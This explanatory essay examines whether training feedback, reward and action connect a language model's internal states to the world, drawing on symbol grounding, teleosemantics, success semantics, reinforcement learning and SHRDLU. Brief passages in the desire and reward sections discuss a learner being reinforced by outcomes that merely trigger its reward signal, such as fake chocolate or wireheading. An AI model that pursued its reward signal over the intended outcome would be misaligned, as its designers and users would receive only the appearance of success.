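# Whether feedback, reward and action connect an AI system's words to the world

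## What it takes for an internal state to be about the world

The symbol grounding problem is the question of how symbols inside a machine could stand for things in the world when the machine only turns symbols into other symbols. The psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, explained it with the example of someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it using only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. Harnad thought this task difficult but not hopeless, since cryptologists have done something very similar with ancient languages. But cryptologists already have a first language and years of experience of the things people write about. Someone learning Chinese from the dictionary as a first language would have neither, and Harnad thought a purely symbolic computer program was in that position.

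A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also seems to be in this position. In the basic case, it is trained only on text. The model splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, punctuation marks), turns each token into a long list of numbers called a vector, and uses the vectors to compute how likely each possible next token is. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors. The philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that replacing symbols with vectors doesn't solve the puzzle, because arithmetic on numbers is no more obviously about coconuts than shuffling characters is. They retell a story by Bender and Koller in which a very clever octopus taps the telegraph cable between two castaways on separate islands, learns the statistics of their messages, then cuts the cable and answers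 each castaway in place of the other. Its replies may well satisfy the castaways, but the octopus has only ever dealt with signals, so its word "coconut" doesn't seem to be about coconuts.

According to one family of replies, success gives an AI system the contact with the world that it otherwise lacks. If training rewards a system for getting something right, and getting it right depends on the world, then the system's internal states may come to stand for the parts of the world on which success depended. The reward might come from a human judge, tests run on a program, a communication partner or a physical task. Assessing these replies first requires an account of what makes an internal state stand for something.

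Referential grounding is the connection between a representation and the thing in the world that it stands for. The word "Paris" has it, and so does a map of Paris, even though a map understands nothing. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore do not claim that language models understand language or have any conception of truth. The philosophical theories they draw on are similarly limited in aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) classes them as theories of referential content. An earlier version of the entry adds that they do not usually concern how anyone grasps a meaning or is conscious of it, since grasping a meaning already presupposes states that have one. Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) also treats some unnoticed processing as representation, so on that account a state need not be conscious to represent something.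 For example, a person walking down a street adjusts each step to the path and the passers-by without attending to either.

Harnad proposed grounding elementary symbols in sensory representations. The symbol "horse", for example, would connect to a learned detector for the features that distinguish horses from anything they might be confused with. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this only links one representation to another, without explaining how the sensory representation connects to horses. If they are right, giving an AI system a camera or a database of facts would not by itself connect its words to the world.

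### Why correlation is not enough

Correlation is the obvious candidate for what connects an internal state to the world. A state carries information about something when the two are correlated, so that we can infer one from the other. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) compares how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists talk about representation. It defines carrying information as statistical dependence between the state and some feature of the world.

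Language models have plenty of connection to the world through their training text, which was shaped by its writers' dealings with the world. This connection is indirect, but Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that much human knowledge is indirect too. In their example, people can talk about enriched uranium even though hardly anyone has been near it.

Nearly everything carries information about something, because every effect carries information about its cause. Heart rate carries information about excitement, and green leaves carry information about past sunlight, but few people would say that a leaf represents past sunlight. The problem is worse in large neural networks. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, cite a mathematical result by Gröger and colleagues that chance correlations between a model's internal activity and any given property become more numerous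 as models grow. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the similarities that earlier researchers had reported between the internal states of different models disappeared. A correlation between a large model's internal state and the weather, for example, is therefore weak evidence that the state represents weather.

Correlation also doesn't determine which one thing an internal state represents. Certain cells in the visual cortex respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Baker and colleagues note that if carrying information were enough for representation, such a cell would represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and an element of surface texture, all at once.

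Most seriously, a representation must be able to be wrong, and correlation leaves no room for error. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. If Joan sees a small fox and thinks it is a cat, she should count as mistaken. But if the state in her head means whatever causes it, then it means "cat or small fox", and she is right. The same reasoning would make every apparent mistake correct. Baker and colleagues make a related point with a person who puts on glasses that flip the image reaching the eyes and then reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual states depend on the scene as strongly as anyone else's, so the amount of information in them gives no reason to call them wrong.

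### Function, and what the frog sees

We still need a standard that distinguishes what a state does from what it is supposed to do. In biology, the notion of function provides one. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting it, which is why we call the gland damaged. On the most widely held view, a trait's function is whatever selection favoured it for. Hearts both pump and thump, but only the pumping helped ancestral animals survive, so pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. "Supposed to" here marks the difference between working and malfunctioning, without implying a moral obligation or a designer.

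The philosopher Fred Dretske combined the ideas of information and function. In his terms, a ringing doorbell indicates a visitor if, in that neighbourhood, the probability of a visitor given a ring is one. If squirrels started ringing doorbells, a ring would no longer indicate a visitor. Indication cannot be false, because if there is no visitor, the ring did not indicate one. But a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to do it, just as a gland can fail to secrete. Theories that build on this idea, called teleosemantics, hold that a state represents what evolution or learning selected it to carry information about or respond to.

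Philosophers' standard example is the frog, which darts out its tongue at anything suitably small, dark and moving. In its habitat, such things are often enough edible. Some state in the frog's visual system triggers the tongue. Philosophers have argued for decades about what that state represents, and their disagreement is a good introduction to the three theories that matter most here.

Ruth Millikan looks at how the rest of the animal uses the state. She calls the visual system a producer and the prey-catching mechanism a consumer. The consumer's function is to provide food, because prey-catching mechanisms spread among frogs by feeding them. What the state means depends on how it had to correspond to the world for snapping to feed ancestral frogs on the occasions when it did. There had to be food where the frog snapped, so the state means that there is frog food here, now. By the same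 reasoning, the slap of a beaver's tail, which sends other beavers diving for cover, means "danger". The account also extends to whole systems of signals, such as honeybee dances, in which the length and direction of the waggle run correspond by a rule to the distance and direction of nectar.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one attraction of Millikan's theory is that a signal need not be reliable. It only has to have been right often enough to benefit the systems that use it. Paul Pietroski illustrates a problem for the theory with a story about the kimu, imaginary colour-blind creatures. A mutation gives some of them a state that red things trigger and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb a hill to look at something red. The mutation spreads only because the climb happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's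 theory, the state means something like "fewer snorf this way", even though the kimu may never have seen a snorf and would run towards a red flag in a crowd of them. Millikan accepts this result, but Pietroski thinks it is absurd.

Karen Neander's theory bases a state's content on what the system producing it responds to. A visual system has what Neander calls a response function, meaning that selection favoured it for going into a certain state when certain things cause it to. Selection can only favour a sensitivity that ancestors had, and no frog's eye was ever sensitive to nutritional value. The frog's state therefore means that something small, dark and moving is present, and the kimu's state means red. A second clause rules out the light on the retina as the content, because selection favoured responding to the light as a means of responding to the object. On this account, a frog that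 snaps at an inedible speck has made no visual error, but a frog with a damaged thalamus that attacks an experimenter's hand or its own limbs has. Neander offers the theory for sensory states only, which limits its use for language, because a thought can be about future events that can't have caused it.

Nicholas Shea starts from outcomes. Shea calls an outcome robust when a system produces it in response to a range of different inputs and across a range of relevant external conditions, and stabilised when its past consequences help to explain why the system still produces it. An internal state then gets its content from the relation to the world, often a correlation, that explains how the system manages to bring the outcome about. (Map-like resemblance can do the same job as correlation.)

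Shea also lengthens the list of processes that can do the stabilising, which includes natural selection, learning with feedback, and the persistence of an individual organism. In an experiment, a volunteer learns to press the F key for one image and the J key for another because those presses earn points that the experimenter later exchanges for money. The past earnings explain the present habit without our also having to explain why money motivates people. A bacterium tumbles off in a new direction when harmful chemicals build up around it, and it survives to tumble again partly because tumbling kept it alive. Shea draws the categories narrowly to exclude cases like a leaking gas hose that goes on leaking because it poisons everyone who comes to mend it.

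Learning is the important factor for artificial systems. Landau and Keren note that a theory based only on evolution would be hard to apply to language models, which did not evolve, so they turn to Shea's theory. Shea also allows a designer's intentions to confer functions. Success semantics, a related theory, starts from the actions that beliefs help to succeed.

From this literature Coelho Mollo and Millière distil a test that one can apply to a machine. An internal state represents a thing if it meets two conditions:

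- the state carries information about the thing;
- evolution or learning selected the state because it carries that information.

The second condition implies that the state is used, since a state that never affected what the system did could not have been selected for anything. It also allows for error, because a state can have a function and fail to fulfil it. Millikan's view fits the formula least well, because she argued that perceptual systems do not strictly have the function of producing correlations. A function is world-involving if its fulfilment depends on how things are outside language. A language model needs functions of this kind for its states to be about anything other than text.

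### Fly, food, or small dark moving thing

The two conditions do not give a single answer for the frog. Its state carries information about flies, about food and about small dark moving things. Fodor asked readers to imagine a pond where all flies, and only flies, are small, dark and moving. Snapping at flies would have been exactly as adaptive there as snapping at small dark moving things, so the frog's history does not seem to determine which of them the state is about.

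The usual reply is that selection is causal. The heart's thumping always accompanied its pumping, but only the pumping did any good. This reply rules out effects that merely accompany a useful one, but it doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties contributed to selection. The frog got fed by detecting small dark moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the pattern with antelopes in which selection favoured an altered haemoglobin. It increased oxygen uptake, which let the animals climb higher, find better pasture, and so survive and breed. Each of these effects helped to spread the trait, so each has some claim to be its function.

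Millikan ties the content of the frog's internal state to what the frog eats, and Neander ties it to what the frog sees. Nicholas Agar combines the two into "small, dark, moving frog food". Manolo Martínez prefers the natural kind that explains why the properties go together, roughly "fly". A snap at a drifting speck is a mistake on some of these readings but correct on Neander's. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, which offers its own solution, lists more than a dozen earlier attempts and reports a consensus that none is convincing. Bergman suggests accepting the indeterminacy, which on this view resembles ordinary vagueness and need not spread to human beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière think the worry is misguided once one treats theories of content as scientific explanations of behaviour.

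This relaxed attitude seems fair for the frog, because all the serious candidates for what its state is about are things outside the frog. The state is therefore about the world whichever candidate is correct. The attitude is harder to defend for a language model, whose situation is closer to one of Dretske's examples. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them towards magnetic north and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. A bar magnet held above them will draw them up to their deaths. If the magnets' function is to indicate low oxygen, they have misrepresented where it is, but if their function is to indicate magnetic north, they have worked perfectly. Similarly, a state in a language model that carries information about rain does so through words about rain. If the state is about only the words, the model still connects words only to other words, as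 in Harnad's dictionary.

Dretske suggested that a creature able to keep learning new ways to detect the same distant thing represents the thing itself, because no fixed list of nearer cues covers all those ways. Critics dispute whether this works. Another approach is to use Neander's asymmetry between means and end, and ask whether training favoured a response to certain words as a means of responding to rain.

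### How training might count as selection

In pre-training, the first stage of training a language model, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous body of text. The penalty for each prediction is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a penalty of about 4.6. In a step called a gradient update, an algorithm then calculates which way to change each of the model's billions of parameters (adjustable numbers) to lower the penalty, and moves each one slightly in that direction.

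Fine-tuning is any later training that adjusts the pre-trained model. In instruction tuning, the model learns from examples of instructions with good responses. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements of which of two responses is better. Reinforcement learning is training in which a system acts, receives a reward (a number that measures how well the attempt went) and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned high rewards. The best-known method of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the judgements to train a second model that predicts how people would score a response, and the predicted score serves as the reward. Rewards can also come from a program that runs automatic tests.

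The case for calling training a form of selection is that a network's internal states are there because of what they did, as hearts are. A parameter has its present value because changes in that direction lowered the penalty or raised the reward, and the internal states that depend on it persist for the same reason. Training doesn't much resemble natural selection, since there is one network and no population of rivals leaving offspring. But the philosopher Justin Garson has argued that selection requires only that some things last while others do not, with no copying involved. Coelho Mollo and Millière also treat training as selection through learning, which stabilises the roles that internal states play.

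Even then, one has to show what a given state was selected for, since training can also leave by-products. The most useful evidence comes from changing the state and checking whether the output changes as it should if the state has its supposed content. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its internal activity that encoded each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they changed a piece from "yours" to "mine" inside the model, its predictions of legal moves shifted to fit the altered board. The state carries information about the board, the model uses that information, and tracking the board is a good way to predict moves, so it is reasonable to think that training kept the state because it tracks the board. However, Othello has strict rules and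 only a few kinds of fact, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pre-training alone to produce such states only in limited domains.

On this account, whether a state has content depends on its history, so a network that by coincidence had the same parameters as a trained one would have no contentful states. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this consequence, though many people find it incredible in the parallel human case of "Swampman", a duplicate of a person formed by chance.

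For ordinary language models, the harder question is what counts as success. In pre-training, a prediction succeeds if it matches the next token, so success is defined by text alone. Coelho Mollo and Millière call next-token prediction the model's proximate function and argue that the model's internal states can acquire further, ultimate functions by helping with that prediction. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a model that keeps track of the situation can predict more text with fewer parameters than one that memorises phrasings. Its states can therefore acquire functions that involve the world without any reward from outside the text, though these functions still depend on how closely the text follows the facts. A reward can make success depend on something other than matching text, as when a judge prefers a true answer to an equally fluent false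 one, or a robot is rewarded only if a cup reaches the shelf.

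## From successful action to content: success semantics and learning from reward

A robot that earns reward only when a cup reaches a shelf will do better if its internal states track the cup. Success semantics turns this link between accuracy and success into a theory of content, on which a belief is true in just those conditions in which actions based on it would satisfy the agent's desires. Unlike teleosemantics, which explains a state's content by what evolution or learning selected the state to do, success semantics explains it only by what the state disposes the agent to do now.

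The idea comes from the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who in 1927 discussed a chicken that avoids certain caterpillars. Avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous, so Ramsey thought we could credit the chicken with the belief that they are. Nanay (2012) points out in *Success semantics* that Ramsey meant this only for simple beliefs and excluded those that people express in words. This restriction makes the idea harder to apply to a language model.

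In 1990, J. T. Whyte dropped the restriction and proposed that when a belief and a desire together cause an action, the belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that the action will fulfil the desire. *Success Semantics* (Shojaeenejad, 2017) illustrates this with someone who wants bread, believes that the nearby shop is a bakery, and so goes there to buy a loaf. The trip succeeds if the shop is a bakery, so that is what the belief represents. If the shop sells shoes, the trip fails and the belief was false.

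The trip also depends on other beliefs, such as that the shop is open on Friday mornings and that bread costs about $3. Whyte therefore begins with the whole set of beliefs behind an action and isolates a single belief by comparing the different sets it belongs to. Someone who believes the shop is a bakery might also phone it, because they want to learn a bread recipe and believe a friend works there. The phone call doesn't depend on the price of bread, and the purchase doesn't depend on the friend, but both depend on the shop being a bakery. Nanay compares the procedure to solving simultaneous equations.

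The theory handles mistakes well. Someone who mistakes a cat for a dog on a dark night may put out dog food. A cat caused the belief, but the action would have succeeded if the animal had been a dog, so the belief is about a dog and is false. The theory also does not require a history. Swampman would have beliefs as soon as he was disposed to act on them, and a chance duplicate of a trained network would have whatever contents the original has.

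### Where desires get their content

Whyte's formulation explains the content of beliefs by the fulfilment of desires. But a desire for bread is fulfilled only by getting bread, so the desire must already have content. The obvious explanation of that content is that a desire for bread makes the agent do things that would bring bread if the agent's beliefs were true. This is circular, because it relies on the content of beliefs, which the formulation was supposed to explain.

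In 1991 Whyte tried to break the circle with a set of basic desires whose content does not depend on any belief. A basic desire is for a certain outcome if that outcome ends the desire and reinforces the behaviour that led to it, meaning that the agent becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour when the desire returns. Whyte needs reinforcement because a desire can end without being fulfilled. In an example from *Whyte on Desire Fulfilment Conditions*, a glass of sour milk ends hunger, but nobody who drinks it learns to look for sour milk the next time. Once the content of the basic desires is fixed, Whyte can use them to explain beliefs, and then use the beliefs to explain more complicated desires.

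Imitations are a problem for this proposal. Shojaeenejad describes fake chocolate with the taste, smell and crunch of the real thing. Eating it would end a desire for real chocolate and reinforce the behaviour that led to eating it, so by Whyte's criterion the desire was never specifically for chocolate. Whyte replied that a desire's content is what would go on satisfying and reinforcing it however much the agent's senses improved. Anandi Hattiangadi objected that we can't decide what counts as an improvement without assuming what the agent wants, which makes the account circular again. Shojaeenejad concedes more, allowing the most basic desires to be for experiences, such as a chocolate-like taste. Beliefs about the world, and desires for things in it, then have to be built up in stages.

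A machine that learns from reward faces the same difficulty. Any outcome that triggers the reward signal reinforces the behaviour that produced it, even if that outcome only resembles the one the designers intended.

### Holes in the flask

Robert Brandom published the main objection to success semantics in 1994. He argued that true beliefs do not guarantee success. In Nanay's example, someone knows that the cookies are in the cupboard and that the cupboard is in the kitchen, but doesn't know that the cupboard is locked. They fail to get the cookies although every belief they acted on was true. González de Prado Salas (2018), in *Still Unsuccessful*, gives the example of trying to drink from a flask with a hole in it, and adds that there is no end to such obstacles. The cap may be stuck, or something in the water may have made it undrinkable. If a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees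 success, then the belief that there is water in the flask would also have to mean that the flask has no hole, that its cap is loose, and so on.

Whyte answered that people who act also believe that nothing will get in their way. If an obstacle makes the action fail, that belief was false, so the failure doesn't count against the theory. Nanay replies that people don't need this belief in order to act. They can act as long as they don't believe that there is an obstacle, and they often try things that they think have only some chance of working. If the belief is instead defined as whatever has to be true for the action to succeed, Nanay argues, then it is trivial that true beliefs guarantee success, and the theory explains nothing.

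González de Prado Salas thinks the charge of triviality goes too far, because we could still compare different actions to work out what each ordinary belief contributes. But this comparison may never remove every irrelevant condition from a belief's content. Someone who believes that the water in a pot is boiling, for example, might cook pasta in it or use it to set a thermometer to 100°C. Rotten pasta would spoil only the meal, and a lot of salt would spoil only the measurement, so comparing the two actions removes both conditions. Very low air pressure, however, would spoil both the meal and the measurement. Another action might remove that condition too, but children and animals can do only a few things with a given belief, and even adults can do only finitely many.

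Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel proposed that beliefs about obstacles are implicit. Someone drinking from a flask may never have thought about holes, but the experience of drinking would justify the judgement that the flask has no hole. González de Prado Salas points out that this account works only when the action succeeds. To explain failure, the theory has to attribute to the drinker a false belief that the flask has no hole, but getting no water would hardly justify that belief.

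Simon Blackburn gave up the claim that truth guarantees success and tried to explain only the successes. On this version, a mental term refers to a thing if, when actions based on the term succeed, they typically do so partly because of something about that thing. A leaking flask is therefore not a counterexample. But successes also depend on the absence of obstacles, and some of these absences may be common to every action based on the term. One could count only the conditions that belong in a good explanation of the success, but González de Prado Salas doubts that there is a fixed list of such conditions. A biologist interested in the aerodynamics of a hunting bird would mention the air when explaining how the bird caught an insect, while other biologists might explain the catch well without mentioning the air.

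Nanay's own repair covers only pragmatic representations, Nanay's term for the states that directly guide movement. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift their view to the left miss at first and then learn to hit the basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again until they relearn the throw. Nanay argues that their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same throughout, so something other than belief must be guiding the throw. On Nanay's account, a pragmatic representation is correct under the condition that raises the probability of the action's success, regardless of the agent's other mental states.

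Too many conditions raise the probability of success. González de Prado Salas imagines a frog that represents a target at a certain point and shoots its tongue there. If the frog lives in the Northern Hemisphere, it is more likely to hit a target in that hemisphere than one outside it. It is also more likely to hit a target slightly to the right of that point than one somewhere else in the universe, since the tongue may stray to the right. Picking the condition that raises the probability most does not help, because adding "and there is no gust of wind" would raise it further.

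These objections seriously weaken success semantics as a complete theory of what each belief means. González de Prado Salas suspects that they also affect Millikan's teleosemantics, since the successes that explain why a mechanism evolved also depended on the absence of obstacles. But González de Prado Salas accepts that success conditions might fix the content of states that are directly about action, such as the perception that one can drink from this glass. Holes, air pressure and gusts of wind are all outside the agent, so, as with the frog, the state is about the world on any of these readings. The fake chocolate is a bigger worry than the locked cupboard when asking whether reward can ground an AI system's states, because it raises the possibility that success consists only in a certain signal.

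### The bird and the red pellets

Whyte used reinforcement to explain what desires are for. Fred Dretske used it to explain how an internal state comes to represent something and to guide action. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, states Dretske's account as three conditions:

- the system has internal states of some type that correlate with a feature of its environment;
- the system learns to behave in a certain way when it is in one of those states;
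- the correlation is part of the reason why it learns this.

A bird pecks at various things as it explores. Its visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view, and the pellets taste good, so the bird learns to peck when it is in that state. Before this learning, the state only carried information about red pellets, but now the bird uses it as a sign of them. In Dretske's view, the state has come to represent red pellets, and we can explain the pecking by what the state represents, because its correlation with red pellets is part of why it now causes pecking. A thermostat does not qualify, because its designer connected low temperature to heating.

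Butlin argues that the three conditions are too weak to define an agent, because an ordinary image classifier meets them. AlexNet, a neural network from 2012, sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. In its supervised training, each picture came with the correct label, and an algorithm adjusted the network's parameters to make that label more likely. Some pattern of activity in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connected that pattern to the output "panda" because of the correlation. But AlexNet doesn't seem to be trying to achieve anything. It has the function of classifying pictures, but a heart also has a function, pumping blood, and isn't an agent.

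### How reward travels backwards

According to Butlin, AlexNet has no way to learn from the consequences of its outputs. Its answer to one picture does not affect which picture comes next, and the feedback it receives is the correct answer. A system trained by reinforcement learning receives only a numerical reward and a new situation, which its own action helped to bring about. It therefore has to learn how to reach the situations in which reward is available. Butlin's example is DQN, which learned to play Atari video games from the pixels on the screen, with the game score as its reward. A move in such a game may add nothing to the score but be necessary to reach the highest scores.

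DQN copes with this by estimating how much total reward will follow from each action *a* in each situation *s*. This estimate is written Q(s, a). After each action, the system corrects the estimate using a quantity called the temporal-difference error:

R + γQ(s', a') − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the system has just received, s' is the new situation, and a' is the action that looks best there by current estimates. The discount factor γ, usually a little below one, makes later rewards count for less. The first two terms together are a better-informed estimate than the old one because they include what the system has just found out. The system raises Q(s, a) if the error is positive and lowers it if the error is negative.

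Suppose a system plays a game with two rooms. In the first room, it can pick up a coin, which earns 2 points and ends the game, or open a door, which earns nothing. The door leads to a chest, and opening the chest earns 10 points and ends the game. Every estimate starts at 0, γ is 0.9, and the system changes an estimate by half the error each time. It happens to choose the door on its first two attempts.

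| Attempt | Action | Error | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the door | 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Open the chest | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 10 | 5 |
| 2 | Open the door | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | Open the chest | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = 5 | 7.5 |

On the first attempt, the door's estimate doesn't change, because the system hasn't yet learned that the chest behind it is valuable. On the second, the chest's new estimate raises the door's to 2.25, which is already higher than the value of a coin worth 2 points. With more attempts, the door's estimate will approach 9, which is 0.9 × 10. The system learns to open the door because of what this leads to, although opening the door never earns any points itself.

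Butlin calls behaviour of this sort instrumental and argues that it gives the whole system a goal, whereas supervised learning gives only functions. For Butlin, whether a system is an agent depends on how it learned. A second network trained by supervised learning to copy an expert player's every move would not be an agent, because its training only compared each move with a given answer. A system that learns which of several slot machines pays best would not be an agent either, because its choices never change the situation it faces next. Butlin also excludes language models that have had only pre-training, because their predictions during training do not affect the text they see next. A system that learned by reinforcement and then stopped learning does count, because its past learning still explains what it does.

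Butlin's argument is about agency, not representation. The test that Coelho Mollo and Millière propose for representation requires only functions, so a classifier with no goals could still have states that represent things. Reinforcement learning adds something that could play the part of a desire in success semantics, but it may be only a desire for points.

It is also unclear how far the states of such a system are about the physical world. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) note in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards* that in reinforcement learning the "environment" is a formal set of situations that comes with the algorithm. When the algorithm predicts the result of an action, it predicts one of these situations. In the two-room game, "door" and "chest" are only our names for entries in a table. But a robot hand that has to pick up a real leaf will fail unless its formal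 environment corresponds well enough to the leaf's location, size and distance. Even then, Rusanen and colleagues warn, the feedback may cause the controller to adjust without representing anything. Success at a physical task is therefore better evidence of contact with the world than a high score in a table, but we would still need to look inside the system to see what its states do.

### Content as the direction of learning

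Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues against Dretske that a history of reward cannot settle what a state represents. If a state represents only what it correlated with perfectly during learning, the learner made no mistakes while learning, which is unrealistic. If imperfect correlation is enough, a bird that learned to catch flies raises the same problem as the frog, because reward doesn't determine whether the bird's state represents flies, prey or small dark moving specks.

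Buckner's solution appeals to future learning. When a prediction fails, some animals revise the state behind it so that the state tracks something in the world more closely. The state's content is whatever this error correction, working properly in the animal's environment, would very probably lead the state to track better. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. Her concept had never distinguished cats from tigers, so nothing in her past shows that she was wrong. But children who make this mistake reliably learn to correct it, so Buckner concludes that her concept was already about cats. A frog that keeps snapping at pellets whatever happens has no content of this kind, because it never corrects the error.

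This might look circular, since it explains content by error correction, and an error seems to be a mismatch with content. Buckner replies that the animal can detect an error without knowing the final content, by comparing what it predicted with what it now senses. A hunter who takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers, and notices when they don't come. These expectations come from simpler states that already have content from evolution or basic learning. For the same reason, the future does not have to act on the present. A particular revision can also be a mistake, because content depends on where the revisions would settle over time.

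Thomas Bugnyar, Stephan Reber and Buckner tested a related idea on ravens in 2016. Ravens hide food more carefully when another raven can see them, but sceptics thought they might only be reacting to where the other bird was looking. The researchers first taught ravens to use a peephole to watch a person hide food, which the birds could then steal. Later the ravens hid food next to an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven. The ravens guarded the food as they did when another raven was watching, although there was no gaze to react to. Buckner takes this as evidence that the ravens had been representing seeing all along, though some sceptics remain unconvinced.

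Buckner's theory gives limited support to the claim that rewards from people ground an AI system's states. It requires the learner to detect its own errors, and Buckner rejects training in which an outside teacher supplies the right answer, because the teacher would then supply what a theory of content has to explain. Pre-training fits the theory better, since the model checks its predictions against its input. But the input is text, so correcting those predictions may only improve the model's grasp of text. The theory also seems to rule out this kind of content in a model that can no longer learn, whereas Butlin would still count such a model as an agent if it had learned by reinforcement.

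### Whether reward is success or evidence of it

This leaves open how reward relates to success. In the two-room game, earning points is success. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, examine the conditions under which having any goal could amount to maximising the expected total of a reward signal. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, denies that natural agents work this way, and proposes that a reward signal is evidence about how valuable something is and that the agent is trying to obtain the value, not the signal.

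De Font-Reaulx arrives at this view by rejecting two alternatives. The first is that reward consists of the innate signals that food, sex and injury set off. Love and science would then be only means of producing those signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them directly (wireheading). The second is that reward consists in achieving goals we have acquired, such as proving a mathematical conjecture. But this doesn't explain how we learned those goals, because learning already requires something to aim at.

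De Font-Reaulx draws a comparison with vision. Signals from the retina help us judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the distance, not the retina. Similarly, a pleasant taste may raise our estimate of a food's value, though the estimate is not about the taste. An artificially produced reward is then like an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its source. Other evidence can also change the estimate. Someone may want a donut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, before tasting it.

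Treating reward as evidence of value hardly changes the mathematics of learning. A hidden quantity fixes how valuable each outcome is, and the reward signal is a noisy observation of it. If the signal is right on average, the usual temporal-difference updates still lead to the true values in simple cases, but they do not if the signal is systematically misleading. In de Font-Reaulx's example, healthy eating is what matters but the signal responds to sugar. Eating the fake chocolate was a success if reward constitutes success, but if reward is only evidence, it may have been a mistake that the agent could later discover.

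However, the proposal does not by itself connect an agent to the world. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who does everything for the sake of holiness, and says that we could explain Kurt's psychology even if nothing in the world is holy. The proposal also concerns natural agents. In an artificial system like DQN, the score drives the learning and is also what the system is meant to maximise, and nothing in the system represents a further value that the score might measure inaccurately. By contrast, in cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which de Font-Reaulx cites as a relative of the proposal, a machine is not given a person's values and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about them. So whether a human rating or a passed test is success, or only a sign of it, depends on how the system uses it.

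## SHRDLU: words linked to a simulated world by its programmer

A program can carry out instructions without receiving a reward. Coelho Mollo and Millière give SHRDLU as a classic example of the symbolic programs that Harnad had in mind. Terry Winograd wrote it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1968 and 1970, according to the web page *SHRDLU*. A person typed commands, questions and statements about toy blocks on a table, and the program moved the blocks with a robot hand and typed replies. The table, blocks and hand were all simulated, and the computer drew them on a screen.

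Winograd's *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program* (1971) represents the scene as a list of facts. Each object has an arbitrary name, such as :B6, and the facts give its kind, colour, shape, size and position, and what it rests on. The scene starts with five blocks, three pyramids and a box. The program has all these facts from the beginning because Winograd assumed that the robot had some sort of eye. The physics is also simple. Objects never rotate, the hand lifts them as if with a magnet, and each object rests on whatever is directly below its centre of gravity, so the program doesn't recognise that anything holds up a simple bridge.

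### Word meanings as procedures

Winograd's main idea was to store knowledge as programs instead of lists of rules. Applied to the meanings of words, this approach is called procedural semantics. Winograd illustrated its advantage with a thesis that is acceptable if it is long or contains a persuasive argument. A logical formula can state this condition, but a procedure can also specify checking the length first, which might save the trouble of reading the thesis.

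In SHRDLU's dictionary, the entry for "block" requires an object listed in the program's facts as a block, and the entry for "red" requires one listed as red. The entry for "big" requires an object larger than 200 by 200 by 200 units, which the program tests by checking whether the object's three dimensions add up to more than 600. Winograd pointed out that a big flea is much smaller than a little elephant, and that a procedure could handle this by comparing an object with others of its kind, but a fixed size was enough for the blocks world. Other words needed longer programs. For example, the entry for "one", as in "the green one", searches the earlier conversation for the noun it replaces.

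The grammar is also a set of programs, which can check word meanings and the scene before they reach the end of a sentence. For example, "put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" could mean moving a pyramid that is already on a block into the box, or moving the pyramid onto a block that is already in the box. When a user typed this command, only the second reading fitted the scene, so the program used it. SHRDLU's response to a sentence therefore depends on the scene as well as on the other words in the conversation.

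### From a sentence to a moved block

Winograd's sample conversation begins with the command "pick up a big red block". The grammar program for clauses finds a verb at the start and classifies the sentence as a command. The dictionary lists "pick up" as a verb that needs an object, so the clause program calls another program to look for a noun phrase. That program identifies "a" as a singular article, "big" and "red" as adjectives and "block" as a singular noun.

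The meaning programs then work backwards from the noun and build a description of an object X:

- X is a block: (#IS X #BLOCK)
- X is red: (#COLOR X #RED)
- X is bigger than the fixed size: (#MORE #SIZE X (200 200 200))

Because the command says "a" rather than "the", the program passes this description to the procedure for picking things up without first choosing an object. The procedure can then choose whichever matching object is easiest to reach. In this scene, only the red block :B6 matches, because the other red block is a 100-unit cube whose dimensions add up to only 300. A green block, :B7, is sitting on top of :B6.

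The planning part of the program now breaks the task into smaller goals:

1. To pick up :B6, the hand must grasp it and then rise.
2. Before the hand can grasp :B6, the top of :B6 must be clear.
3. The facts include (#SUPPORT :B6 :B7), so the hand must first get rid of :B7.
4. To get rid of :B7, the program finds an empty space on the table and plans to put the block there. This means grasping :B7, so the grasping procedure runs again, this time for a block with nothing on top.
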